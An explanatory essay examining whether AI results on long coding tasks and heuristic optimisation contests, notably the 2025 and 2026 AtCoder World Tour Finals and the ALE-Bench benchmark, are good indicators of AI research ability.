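# Long coding tasks and heuristic optimisation contests as indicators of AI research ability

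## Why programming results are read as signs of AI research ability

Programming is one of the skills that companies and independent researchers most often test in AI systems. The tests range from short puzzles to projects that would take a skilled person days, and some are contests against people. Some researchers and forecasters also treat the results as evidence of AI research ability, meaning how well a system could do the work that improves AI models. That ability covers choosing research questions, designing and running experiments, and judging the results. Because AI research ability is hard to measure, they use programming scores, which are easy to measure, as a proxy for it.

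AI companies want to automate AI research, and a system that did it well could speed up the development of its own successors. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, a 2025 interview with the investment firm a16z, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki named an automated researcher as their main target. Outsiders have few direct measurements of how close such a system is, so they use programming results as evidence.

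People who read programming results as signs of AI research ability rely mostly on two kinds. Long-horizon tasks take a skilled person hours or days and involve many steps that depend on one another. In heuristic optimisation contests, programmers look for good solutions to a problem whose best possible solution is too hard to compute, and a program gives each solution a numerical score.

### The steps of AI research

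Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics faster if it saw easy problems before hard ones. Her first step is to choose this question over her other ideas for the next month's work. She then designs an experiment. She might train two small models on the same problems, one in order of difficulty and the other in random order. She has to decide beforehand how large a difference would convince her, and whether a result on small models would carry over to large ones. Then she writes the code, runs it on hardware that other teams also want, and interprets the results. If the model trained in order of difficulty scores two points higher, the cause may be the ordering, chance, or a mistake in her code.

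Interpreting experimental results is harder than it sounds. In the a16z interview, OpenAI's research heads described ordinary software bugs that invalidate experiments for months without anyone knowing. They said that finding such a bug can be a breakthrough for a research programme, and that the same is true of mistaken assumptions.

Dividing computing hardware among projects also takes research judgement. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), a later interview, Mark Chen described how each part of the research organisation commits to about three to five large bets, while managers keep a flexible pool of computation for other ideas. He also said that researchers stand out by how often they head in the right direction when the path is unclear, a skill usually called research taste. Earlier in the interview, he called taste a little overrated and advised newcomers to acquire it by replicating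 published papers exactly, so he seems to think people can learn it.

A programming test covers these steps unevenly. It supplies the question and the measure of success, which removes the choice of question and much of the experimental design. It tests the writing of code thoroughly. It usually sets a time limit and a fixed machine, so resources are somewhat scarce, but far less so than when a researcher must choose which of several week-long training runs to use the hardware for. The system has to work out why a program failed or scored badly, but it seldom has to consider whether the measurement itself is wrong.

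Pachocki made a similar distinction in April 2026, in a podcast that The Transcript Desk published as an edited transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He distinguished a "research intern" from a fully automated researcher by how long the system can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern can carry out a particular technical idea, while a full researcher could start from an instruction as loose as "improve the model". Most programming tests come with instructions specific enough for an intern.

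### How heuristic optimisation works

Heuristic contests involve more of the research process than ordinary puzzles do, and a small delivery problem illustrates why. A van must leave its depot, visit four customers on one straight road, and return. Two customers live east of the depot, at 2.5 km and 2.75 km, and two live west of it at the same distances.

Suppose a program starts with a 16 km round trip that visits the nearer eastern customer, the nearer western one, the farther western one, then the farther eastern one. It tries to shorten the route by swapping two consecutive stops. Of the three possible swaps, one leaves the length at 16 km and the other two raise it to 21 km. After the neutral swap the options are the same, so a program that never accepts a longer route stays at 16 km. Visiting both eastern customers first and then both western ones would take 11 km.

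Simulated annealing is a standard way to escape such traps. The program sometimes accepts a change that lengthens the route. It does so with probability exp(-D/T), where D is the added length and T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls during the run. In the example D is 5. With T at 10 the probability is exp(-0.5), or about 0.61, so the program will soon take one of the 21 km routes, and from there one more exchange can bring it to 11 km. With T at 1 the probability is exp(-5), or about 0.007. Lowering the temperature gradually lets the program explore widely at first and then settle into the best region it has found.

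Nobody needs this method for four customers, because a person can check all 12 possible round trips. Twenty customers give about 1.2 × 10^18 round trips, and fifty give about 1.5 × 10^64. Mathematicians have far better methods than checking every trip, and for the plain routing problem they can prove a route optimal even with thousands of stops. These methods often fail when a problem has several vans, delivery windows and awkward new rules invented for a contest. Programmers then settle for the best solution they can find in the time available, and a program called a scorer gives each submission a number so that they can be compared. AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition platform, runs a series of these contests called the AtCoder Heuristic Contest.

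Strong contestants all know the annealing formula, which fits on one line. They compete on everything else: which changes the program should try, how to update the route's length without adding it all up again, how quickly to lower T, and whether annealing suits the problem at all. Theory rarely settles these questions, so contestants guess, alter the program, run it on sample cases, look at the score and guess again.

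### The arguments for the proxy

Much AI research follows the same cycle of guessing and measuring as heuristic contests, which is the most direct support for using programming results as a proxy for research ability. Researchers often try to improve a metric such as the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and no one knows the lowest loss that a given amount of computation could reach. Heuristic contests resemble this work more closely than ordinary programming puzzles do, because an ordinary puzzle has a correct answer that its author already knows.

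Contests differ from research mainly in how long feedback takes and how reliable it is. A contestant can test an idea in seconds or minutes and try dozens in an afternoon. A researcher whose experiment needs a week of training gets few attempts and has to choose them much more carefully. The contestant can also trust the score, because it defines success. The two-point gain in the earlier example is less reliable evidence, because the researcher wants to know whether the method would help a larger model.

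Chen and Pachocki argued in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* that the gap between well-defined and open-ended problems closes as problems get longer. A one-hour puzzle has a limited number of ideas to try. A famous unsolved problem in mathematics is just as well defined, but anyone working on it must decide which fields are relevant and what programme of work to build. They said the same of their own research. Even if their only aim were to reduce the loss on a fixed dataset, it would still be unclear whether they were asking the right questions. Pachocki made the same point in 2026, saying that for a year-long problem the criterion of success may be clear while the right thing to do on the first day is not.

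This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer long tasks to short ones as evidence. It is a weaker reason to rely on the contests OpenAI was discussing at the time. OpenAI's research heads estimated that high-school competitions require about one to five hours of reasoning, and said they next aimed to extend that span. Five hours leave some room for planning, but a contestant who starts down the wrong path loses only a few hours, while a researcher may lose months.

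Another argument draws on the contest records of human researchers. When the a16z interviewer mentioned that an OpenAI system had come second in an AtCoder competition, one of OpenAI's research heads replied that such contests are "real world markers for success in future research". He named AtCoder and two olympiads for school students, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and said that many of the world's best researchers had done very well in them. The published transcript credits the remark to Chen, but it credits every answer to him although Pachocki was also a guest, so it is safest to treat the remark as the joint view of the two research heads.

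Of the three contests in that reply, only AtCoder's heuristic series has the open-ended scoring that makes a contest resemble research. The mathematical olympiad requires proofs, and the informatics olympiad mostly requires programs that solve a problem exactly. The case for treating the olympiads as signs of research ability therefore rests largely on the appeal to people's careers.

A month earlier, Pachocki had discussed the olympiads in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), an episode of OpenAI's podcast. He valued them because they require little knowledge and test whether a system can think hard about one problem for one to three hours. He added that there is good evidence the problems are difficult, since many people care about solving them and compete to do so. He thought they were the right milestone for earlier models, which knew a great deal but could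 not think at length. On this account, a contest measures one ability that research requires and that models used to lack. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the one about markers of future success.

The third argument is that much of the labour in AI research is coding, so a system that codes well takes over part of the work whether or not it can do the rest. This argument doesn't require contests to resemble research. Pachocki said that by April 2026 OpenAI was using Codex, its coding tool, for most of its programming, and he took the rapid growth of such tools as a clear signal that the company was on track for its research intern.

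How much faster coding speeds up research depends on how much of the job is coding and on what holds up the rest, so forecasters who start from coding scores must make separate assumptions about research taste and the supply of computation. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that AI makes it ten times faster. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, an uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a stated kind of work) of about 1.8. Even instant coding would give an uplift of only 2. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, when faster coding might lead them to run experiments they would once have skipped. A long task inside existing software is closer to research coding than a contest is, because research code is large, old and shared between many people, while each contest entrant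 writes a new program and throws it away afterwards.

Finally, programming results are convenient because a scorer produces an exact number within minutes, and the number is the same for everyone, whereas a research idea may need months before anybody can say whether it was good. Researchers are also hard to judge quickly. Chen said in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* that it is hard to tell in advance who will be a strong researcher, and that this usually becomes clear six months to a year after someone arrives at OpenAI. Pachocki said his organisation used mathematics as a guide for so long mainly because results in it can be measured. He said it is far easier to establish that a model has solved a mathematical problem than that it has written good software, and that the problems can be as hard as one likes.

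Convenience explains why people use programming results as a proxy for research ability, but it isn't evidence that the proxy is accurate. The convenience may also be temporary. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a summary of a conversation with the team behind OpenAI's olympiad result, notes that evaluation becomes a bottleneck as models work on a problem for longer. The tasks most informative about research are therefore losing the ease of evaluation that made programming tests attractive. The same summary treats competitions as stepping stones and describes the gap between the IMO and real research breakthroughs as large.

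### Why a human track record may not transfer

The argument from people's careers is probably the most persuasive of the four to anyone who has worked in the field, but it needs the most care. Contest success and research success are correlated in people, and Olympiad medallists win major scientific prizes far more often than their small numbers would suggest. But the fact that many top researchers did well in contests doesn't show how likely a good contestant is to become a good researcher, which is what a reader of contest scores wants to know. That chance could be low even if every leading researcher had a medal.

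A teenager who wins a programming medal has usually taught herself a great deal, kept going through failure and enjoyed hard problems for their own sake. The medal is a sign of research ability because those same traits later help her do research. A model can reach the same score in another way, for instance by training on an enormous number of problems that a program can grade, so its score need not be a sign of those traits.

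Contests also leave out abilities that nearly all contestants share. Almost every olympiad student can remember last week's work, learn from a colleague's remark, and notice that an instrument is broken, so testing these abilities wouldn't help rank them. In models, however, these abilities may be weak or missing. In September 2025, the research heads listed memory retention among the abilities they were still working to extend.

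The medallists who became researchers spent years after their contests learning to do research, often with close supervision. Their contest results predicted how well they would learn research, whereas people usually read a model's score as a sign of what the model can do now.

Contest results still have value. Evan Chen (2016), in *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, was writing about students, not AI, when he objected to dismissing olympiads because they are not research. He wrote that everyone agrees the two activities differ, but that this does not make olympiads useless, just as playing table tennis instead of tennis does not make a champion inferior. He defended olympiads for what they teach, independently of any value for later research in mathematics. Contest results for models can be treated the same way. They show a real skill, and its connection with research has to be measured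 separately.

Pachocki said in a 2026 interview that there is "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research". He may know of internal results that support this, but the evidence he gave in the interview was that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or came from other theoretical fields. This is again a correlation among humans, and showing that the transfer occurs in models would require results from models.

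### Training a model for the test

OpenAI's research heads have given a strong reason for caution, which is more credible because their company benefits when contest results impress the public. The reason concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a grade for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high grades.

They explained in the a16z interview that in the years of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, developers had essentially one method, which was to train a model on a great deal of text and use tests to measure how far its general ability extended. With reinforcement learning, developers can now pick a domain and train a model to be expert in it. The model may then do extremely well on some tests without a comparable gain elsewhere. They gave this caveat only about two minutes before the remark about real-world markers.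 Pachocki had made the same point on OpenAI's podcast, where he said that a developer can make a model disproportionately good at mathematics compared with writing, so that its mathematics scores represent its wider intelligence less well. He added that this does not require training on the benchmarks themselves.

In 2026, Chen used the word "benchmaxing" for finding problems very similar to those in a benchmark and overtraining on them. He also spoke of an "evals crisis", because top systems score so near the maximum on the well-known tests that the tests no longer separate them.

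Specialised training can make contest scores a weaker measure of general ability. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its general ability and a bonus from specialised training. If no model has a bonus, the score tracks general ability perfectly. If the bonus varies as much between models as general ability does, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between score and general ability falls to about 0.71, and the score accounts for only half of the variance in general ability. Two models with equal scores may then perform very differently on other tasks. Programming contests are unusually prone to this problem because the scorer that makes them convenient for testing can also be used to grade answers during training.

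The specialised skill may still be valuable. AI companies need fast programs, so a model that OpenAI had trained narrowly to write them would be useful. The objection is to using a score to infer abilities that the test did not exercise.

### Three questions for each case

A programming result can therefore bear on AI research in several ways, and it helps to ask about them separately.

1. Does the task resemble research? This depends on which steps the task includes, how long it runs, what each attempt costs, and whether the system ever has reason to doubt its own measurements.

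2. Does the score predict research results? Resemblance cannot settle this, and neither can a simple comparison across several years of models, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything and almost any two scores will rise together. More telling would be models of about the same age that differ in their contest scores, or a single model that a developer has trained hard for contests. If the better contestant also does better research, the proxy has earned some trust.

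3. Does the skill itself improve AI systems? Someone who makes a training program run twice as fast has helped to build the next model, even if that person could never have thought of an interesting experiment. For a task of this kind the score measures a piece of the research work directly, and what remains to find out is how large a piece it is.

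## The AtCoder heuristic finals of 2025 and 2026

The second-place finish mentioned in the a16z interview was at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual event in Tokyo for some of the platform's highest-ranked contestants. It has a heuristic division and an algorithm division, where programs must compute exact answers. In July 2025 an OpenAI system lost the heuristic final to one person, and in July 2026 another OpenAI system beat every contestant.

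A heuristic final consists of a single problem. Contestants write a program that must handle any instance of the problem, called a test case, and they may submit a new version every five minutes. A scoreboard shows provisional scores during the contest. AtCoder then runs each contestant's last submission on new test cases and ranks contestants only on those results, so fitting a program to the provisional cases does not help. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave contestants ten hours. The 2026 final ran over two days, with no submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

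AtCoder invites finalists based on their ranking in the previous season's contests. It usually invites twelve, but accounts of the 2025 final differ. The University of Warsaw (2025), where the winner studied, reports 11 participants, while Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that he beat 11 other people.

### Robots and walls

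The 2025 problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, puts between 10 and 100 robots on a 30 by 30 grid that starts with up to two long walls. Each robot has a random starting cell and a random destination. Before any robot moves, the program may add walls anywhere and must sort the robots into groups. It then issues individual commands, which move one robot by one cell, or group commands, which move every robot in a group one cell in the same direction unless a wall or another robot blocks it.

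The goal is to minimise T + 100 × D, where T is the number of commands and D is the total distance, in rows plus columns, between the robots' final positions and their destinations. Leaving one robot one cell short adds as much to the total as 100 commands, so a good program gets every robot to its destination.

Moving the robots one at a time is simple but takes about 2,000 commands, because there are 100 robots and each has about 20 cells to travel on average. Group commands reduce that number only if robots that receive the same commands can finish in different places, and walls make that possible. Suppose one robot has to go five cells to the right and another, in a different row, has to go three. Separately they need eight commands. If they share a group and a wall stands just beyond the second robot's destination, five group commands are enough, because the wall blocks the second robot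 during the last two. This becomes very hard to arrange with dozens of robots, because a wall that helps one robot may obstruct several others, and later commands can move robots that had already arrived.

The grid has 1,740 borders between neighbouring cells, and each can have a wall or not. That allows about 10^524 layouts, not counting the ways to group the robots. AtCoder gave each program two seconds per case, enough to examine only a tiny fraction of the layouts, so the contestant had to decide beforehand what kind of layout the program should try.

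A contestant's score on each case is one billion points times the lowest cost any contestant achieved, divided by the contestant's own cost. The maximum score was therefore 50 billion points on the 50 provisional cases and 2 trillion on the 2,000 final cases.

### The match of July 2025

OpenAI's system worked for the full ten hours without human help. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it started strongly, briefly lost the lead and then regained it. Near the end, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) notes that Dębiak had once worked at OpenAI.

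The provisional scores below come from Briefly's *Developer beats AI in coding battle* (2025) and the final ones from GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). The percentages are shares of the maximum score.

| | Provisional score, 50 cases | Final score, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Psyho | about 45.2 billion (90%) | 1,812,272,558,909 (90.6%) |
| OpenAI's system | about 43 billion (86%) | 1,654,675,725,406 (82.7%) |

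Psyho's lead grew from about 5% to about 9.5% in the final tests. His share of the maximum hardly changed, while the system's fell by about three points. The system may have tuned its program too closely to the provisional cases, which is a familiar mistake in machine learning research too. But 50 cases are a small sample, and the program could also have exceeded the time limit on some final cases, which would have scored zero. AtCoder warned that programs run several percent slower in the final tests. The totals don't show which of these happened.

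A month later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2025), discussed the loss in *Automating Discovery*, a short talk for a research centre at Berkeley. He praised the system for finding some interesting insights and optimising its code very well, but said the winner had worked out a novel approach that "wasn't even in the model's search space".

A search space is the set of possibilities that a search can reach. The delivery program described earlier had a small one because it could only swap consecutive stops. In the robot problem, a program that puts every robot in its own group can keep improving its routes, but it will never find solutions that use shared commands and walls together. Pachocki was talking about a higher-level search, over the kinds of program the model could write. If that search leaves out the right kind, faster code and more careful tuning can only improve a program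 of the wrong kind.

Pachocki compared the result with that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where OpenAI's model solved five problems perfectly and made no progress on the sixth, which also needed a fairly novel insight. He said OpenAI is seeking such insights. Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals* reports that AtCoder's administrator, Yoichi Iwata, similarly found the system excellent at raw optimisation in the final but weaker at creative heuristics.

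Pachocki had little reason to invent a weakness in his own company's system, so his diagnosis deserves some weight. The system still beat every finalist except the winner, and the finalists are among the best heuristic programmers alive, so missing the winning idea doesn't place it below a strong human expert. If a few unusual ideas account for most progress in AI research, a system that lacks them is missing what matters most. But if most progress comes from competent people improving known methods, the 2025 system already had a good part of what the work requires, at least where a scorer can grade each attempt.

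### Light and mirrors in July 2026

AtCoder doubled the first prize to one million yen for 2026. It also offered the Humanity Prevails Award, worth 600,000 yen, to anyone who beat OpenAI's entry and came first. According to Understanding AI, the organisers picked a heuristic problem designed to favour people.

The problem concerned stage lighting. An Hye-min (안혜민), a data journalist at the Korean broadcaster SBS, describes a grid of 20 by 20 cells on which contestants placed mirrors, splitters and absorbing blocks to produce light of a required brightness. There were 100 random target brightnesses, such as 0.214 or 0.731, and a program could change the parts on the grid at most 200 times. Contestants could not rebuild the arrangement for each target within that limit, so they needed a structure that could produce many brightnesses with few changes.

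In a simplified version of the problem, each splitter halves a beam, and the program can switch the resulting beams on and off and add them together. With beams of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it can approximate any target. For 0.731, the sum 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 gives about 0.719. Getting within about a thousandth takes ten beams. But moving from one random target to the next means switching about five of the ten, and the limit is two changes on average. A contestant using this scheme therefore needs another idea or has to accept cruder approximations.

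A human contestant led briefly on the second day, but OpenAI's system won. Psyho wrote that it had "completely demolished" the human contestants. According to An Hye-min, the system scored close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score.

### What a sevenfold lead means

The maximum of 50 billion matches 50 cases under the 2025 scoring rule, so AtCoder probably used that rule or a similar one. Under that rule, a contestant's points depend on what the best entrant achieved, so scoring seven times as many points as the best person does not mean the system was seven times as good.

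Suppose that on a single case the system's cost is 10 and two people have costs of 70 and 84. The system earns a billion points, the better human about 143 million and the other about 119 million. Without the system, the better human would earn a billion points and the other about 833 million, seven times their previous scores with the same code.

The ratio also depends on how low the cost can go. Robots have to travel, so no program can bring the cost of the 2025 problem near zero, and strong entries tend to get fairly similar scores. An error in brightness, however, can shrink almost to zero. If the 2026 cost was mainly such an error, a program that missed its targets by 0.0001 on average would score about seven times as much as one that missed by 0.0007, although the difference would not be visible to an audience. The ratio of the scores therefore doesn't show whether the difference in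 programming skill was large or small.

Psyho estimated the gap in days of work, which is a more useful unit. He told Understanding AI he would guess that people needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, the system did in two days what would take a top contestant perhaps twice as long or more. This is one person's impression, formed just after the contest, but he knows heuristic contests extremely well, and an estimate in days can be compared with the time a research task takes. The 2025 margin of 9.5% can't be converted into days in the same way, but the lead changed hands near the end of that match, so the two sides were probably within hours of each other.

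### Whether the system found a new idea

The system lacked the winning idea in 2025, which raises the question of whether it had one in 2026. It may have found a structure for the lights that no human contestant considered, or it may have used much the same structure as the leading human contestants and refined it further than they could in the time.

The problem gives some support to the first possibility. The organisers meant it to favour people, and with only 200 changes for 100 targets, a poorly structured solution would be hard to fix by tuning. A system that could only refine solutions quickly should have done worse here than on an ordinary heuristic problem.

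On the other hand, a person was briefly ahead on the second day, so by then the system either had no decisive design of its own or had not yet made it work. Psyho's estimate weakly supports the same view. If he thought a few more days would close the gap, he presumably thought the solution was within reach of what people were already doing or could soon work out. The sevenfold score isn't enough to tell whether the system won with a new design, because when errors can approach zero, patient refinement of a shared design can produce as large a ratio as a brilliant new one.

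Comparing the submitted programs would be far better evidence. If the system's program and the best human programs build the same arrangement of splitters, the system won by refinement. The history of the system's scores would also help, since a new structure usually improves the score suddenly, while tuning improves it gradually.

The algorithm final on the following day is better evidence about insight. Psyho described that division's problems as very heavy on thinking and fairly easy to implement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A program either solves the problem or doesn't, so a contestant can't approach the answer by small improvements. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. It solved the hardest, problem E, only after almost six hours and five wrong submissions,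 according to An Hye-min. While watching it work, Psyho remarked that AI had moved past the stage of either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless.

That partly answers Pachocki's diagnosis, especially the part about the olympiad's sixth problem. By 2026 an OpenAI system could find ideas that a dozen of the world's best contestants missed under time pressure. But each problem's author knew that an efficient solution existed, which a researcher can't count on. The heuristic final is closer to research in this respect, but its scores don't show whether the system had a new idea.

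The 2025 loss is therefore no longer good evidence that AI systems fail when a contest calls for an unusual approach, but the 2026 heuristic win alone is weak evidence that they now come up with such approaches themselves.

### Sponsorship and computing power

OpenAI sponsored both events and supplied the AI entrant. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) mentions both roles in the same sentence. A sponsor's system might get a favourable problem or early information about it, and a host that depends on the sponsor's money might not object.

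AtCoder's procedures rule out some of this. In 2025 the problem statement included the random process that generates test cases and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file of seeds for the 2,000 final cases. Changing the file would have changed the fingerprint, so AtCoder could not have swapped the cases unnoticed after seeing the programs. AtCoder also doesn't appear to have favoured the sponsor, which lost the first match and in the second faced a problem that the organisers expected to suit its opponents. These procedures can't rule out that OpenAI knew the problem beforehand, but there is no sign that it did. The sponsorship probably affected how much attention the matches received more than who won them.

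The lack of information about computing power is a more serious difficulty. Particle.news reports that people and AI competed on identical hardware in 2025. That makes sense for running the submitted programs, since AtCoder runs them all under the same time limit, but it can hardly apply to writing them. OpenAI has not disclosed how many copies of its model worked on the problem, or at what cost, whereas Sakana AI published the cost of running the agent that won a shorter AtCoder contest. If OpenAI's system needed a vast number of parallel attempts, its win shows what a company can achieve when attempts cost little, and in AI research they are often expensive.

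Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, partly described the system during the livestream of the algorithm final. The Decoder quotes him as saying that it had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness (the software around the model) to scale up the computation spent on a problem. He did not say how much computation it used.

This description may not fit the heuristic final. An Hye-min compares the model that competed with GPT-5.6 without distinguishing the two divisions, but The Decoder links the remark to the algorithm final. OpenAI entered both finals in the same week, so it may well have used one model for both. It's less clear that the harness was the same. A heuristic problem calls for hours of running programs and comparing scores, whereas an algorithm problem calls for a correct program, so OpenAI may well have used different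 software and much more computation for the heuristic final. Independent results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that the research organisation METR evaluated, therefore can't be treated as results for the system that won the heuristic final.

It is similarly unclear how specialised the 2025 system was. heise online calls it a specially adapted model. Pachocki said that a small team had built it on top of OpenAI's more general machinery. The Decoder, in a review of several contests, reports that OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its systems specifically for each competition. These accounts can all be true if the team adapted the surrounding software, or trained the model for heuristic problems in general. If it did train the model that way, the research heads' caution about specialised training applies to the system's score.

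### Fast feedback and a single problem

Heuristic contests suit an entrant who can write and test many versions quickly. The five-minute wait between submissions allows only about 120 in ten hours, but contestants can test privately as often as they like because AtCoder gives everyone the case generator and a tool for viewing solutions. At two seconds per case, 100 cases take a little over three minutes on one processor and two seconds on a hundred processors. A system that writes code in moments can benefit far more from this speed than a person who needs twenty minutes to make a change.

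But quick iteration wasn't enough for the system to win in 2025, when it lost to someone with a better idea. If people were held back mainly by a lack of time to write code, the longer format of 2026 should have helped them, but they did worse. The overnight pause may have helped them less than it appears, because the published rule stops submissions but doesn't mention other work, so the system could have kept working while people slept. Fast feedback does limit what we can infer from either match about research with slow experiments, though it matters much less for tasks such as making a piece of code run faster.

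Each final also tests only one problem. The 2,000 cases of 2025 measured very precisely how the programs compared on that year's problem about robots and walls, but they don't show whether the order would have been the same on another problem. With twelve people and one system competing in 2025, a system exactly as good as a typical finalist would have had a 2 in 13 chance, about 15%, of finishing in the top two. A typical finalist would have had about an 8% chance of winning in 2026. Neither placing alone would be very surprising. The size of the 2026 win makes luck a poor explanation, and the results on the five algorithm problems that week make it poorer still. The 2025 result is much less robust, and a different problem could easily have put the system first or fifth.

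Comparing the two finals is a risky way to measure one year's progress, because AtCoder changed the problem and the length of the contest, and OpenAI changed the model and possibly the amount of computation. The improvement was surely real, since Minaiev said that six months earlier his team could not have solved most of the 2026 algorithm problems. Measuring its size would require testing successive models on the same large set of heuristic problems with a known amount of computation.

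## ALE-Bench, a benchmark made from heuristic contests

Each of the AtCoder finals tested its entrants on a single problem. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, worked with AtCoder to build a benchmark from 40 past AtCoder Heuristic Contest problems. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and ALE-Agent, a system designed for such problems that later won one of the contests.

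### From a program to a Performance value

Of the 40 problems, 23 come from short contests of about four hours and 17 from long contests of one to two weeks. In one short contest, AtCoder asked for a program that picks 50 of 1,000 food deliveries and plans the shortest route that collects each meal before delivering it. The benchmark also has a "lite" set of ten problems, which are harder on average.

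An AI system works on each problem in a timed session. It reads the problem statement, writes a program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of AtCoder's judging environment. It can test the program on 50 public inputs any number of times, generate more inputs, and view pictures of what the program did. When it submits a final version, the benchmark's software runs that version once on private inputs and the session ends. In the full set, the private inputs are the ones that decided the original contest.

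Raw scores on different problems can't be averaged, because each problem has its own scoring rule. In the delivery problem, a route of length T earns 10^8 / (1000 + T) points. A program whose routes are all 4,000 units long earns 20,000 points on each of 100 inputs, or 2 million in total. The software finds where this total would have ranked among the original entrants, then looks up the value, called Performance, that AtCoder's rating formula gave to that rank. As in the Elo system for chess, Performance depends on the strength of the other entrants as well as on the rank, and it usually lies between 0 and 3,500.

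For example, one of ALE-Agent's programs scored high enough on the private inputs of AHC039, the 39th contest in the series, to have finished 5th, a rank that corresponded to a Performance of 2,880. ALE-Agent entered AHC046 live and finished 154th, for a Performance of 1,915.

Performance depends only on rank, so a scoring rule like the one that probably produced the sevenfold lead in the 2026 final can't inflate it. It also has a ceiling, because two programs that both beat every human entrant receive the same value even if one is far better. Researchers would have to compare their raw scores to tell them apart.

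### Average results and uneven ones

Imajuku and colleagues first tested 22 models in what they called a one-shot setting. A model could revise its program up to four times to fix a failure, but not to improve a program that already worked. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 1,044 on average, while the human average was 1,260. The team then let four models revise their programs for up to four hours and gave them test results after each attempt.

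| Model | One-shot average | Average after revision | Lowest and highest single problem after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | 791 and 2,545 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | −70 and 2,456 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 760 | 1,220 | 383 and 2,440 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | 506 and 2,049 |

Revision raised every model's average by more than 400 points, but results varied widely between problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2,446 on AHC009 but got −70 on AHC020, while o4-mini-high got 791 and 2,545 respectively. Some of the very low results were due to the time limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes submitted programs that ran for 1.98 seconds under a two-second limit, and a single late answer on the private inputs reduces the whole score to zero.

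People perform more consistently than o4-mini-high. The model's rating on AtCoder's scale, which combines a contestant's results over many contests, would have put it in the top 11.8% of active users. People with similar ratings reached a Performance of 1,600 in 56% of their contests, but o4-mini-high did so on 32.5% of the problems, about as often as people rated 400 or 500 points lower. AtCoder wants people to take risks, so its rating formula rewards high results without penalising low ones. The average is therefore a fairer measure for a model that attempts every problem, and by that measure o4-mini-high was only in the top 22.3%.

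All six problems on which o4-mini-high reached 2,000 came from short contests that suited simulated annealing. This limits what the results indicate about research ability, because a researcher can't count on every problem suiting one familiar method.

The models also did worse in long contests, where o4-mini-high averaged 1,307 against 1,677 in short ones. The gap may reflect weak long-horizon reasoning, the time limit, or both. Imajuku and colleagues stopped every model after four hours, even on problems where people had had more than a week, so more time might have narrowed the gap. But o4-mini-high's score on one long problem, AHC045, hardly improved during those four hours, so extra time would not always have helped.

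### The leaderboard in 2026

Sakana AI has continued to test new models. According to the 21 March 2026 version of its *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026), Sakana AI samples 15 responses and keeps the one with the median score on 50 local cases, so the result is closer to a model's typical performance than to its luckiest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes the results and ranks models by average Performance.

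Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench*, a more recent compilation, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It covers 102 models with five different limits on revision, but records only whether AtCoder's rules would accept each program. Two versions of GPT-5.1 had 100% of their programs accepted, compared with 98% for the much older o4-mini-high, 97.5% for GPT-5.5, 96% for Claude Fable 5, and 92% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

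A program is accepted if it gives valid answers within the time and memory limits, so a very poor delivery route counts as much as an excellent one. These figures show that acceptance is close to saturation, and only the quality of the solutions can still separate strong models. They are no reason to think that o4-mini-high is a better heuristic programmer than Claude Fable 5.

### How ALE-Agent searches

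ALE-Agent is a scaffold, or harness, around a model. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked as follows.

1. It gives the model the problem statement and asks for a first set of programs.
2. It runs each program on 50 inputs, which takes about ten seconds, and ranks the programs by how many inputs they handle validly and how well they score.
3. It picks the most promising program that it has not yet expanded and requests 30 revisions in parallel. For each one, the model sees the program, its test results and the best program so far.
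4. It adds advice chosen at random from four prompts that the developers wrote. One is about making the program faster, two concern simulated annealing, and the last recommends beam search, a method that develops several partial solutions side by side.
5. The model plans an improvement and gets three turns to implement it. The agent keeps the best of the three versions and returns to step 2.

In four hours this produces about 1,000 programs per problem. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest.

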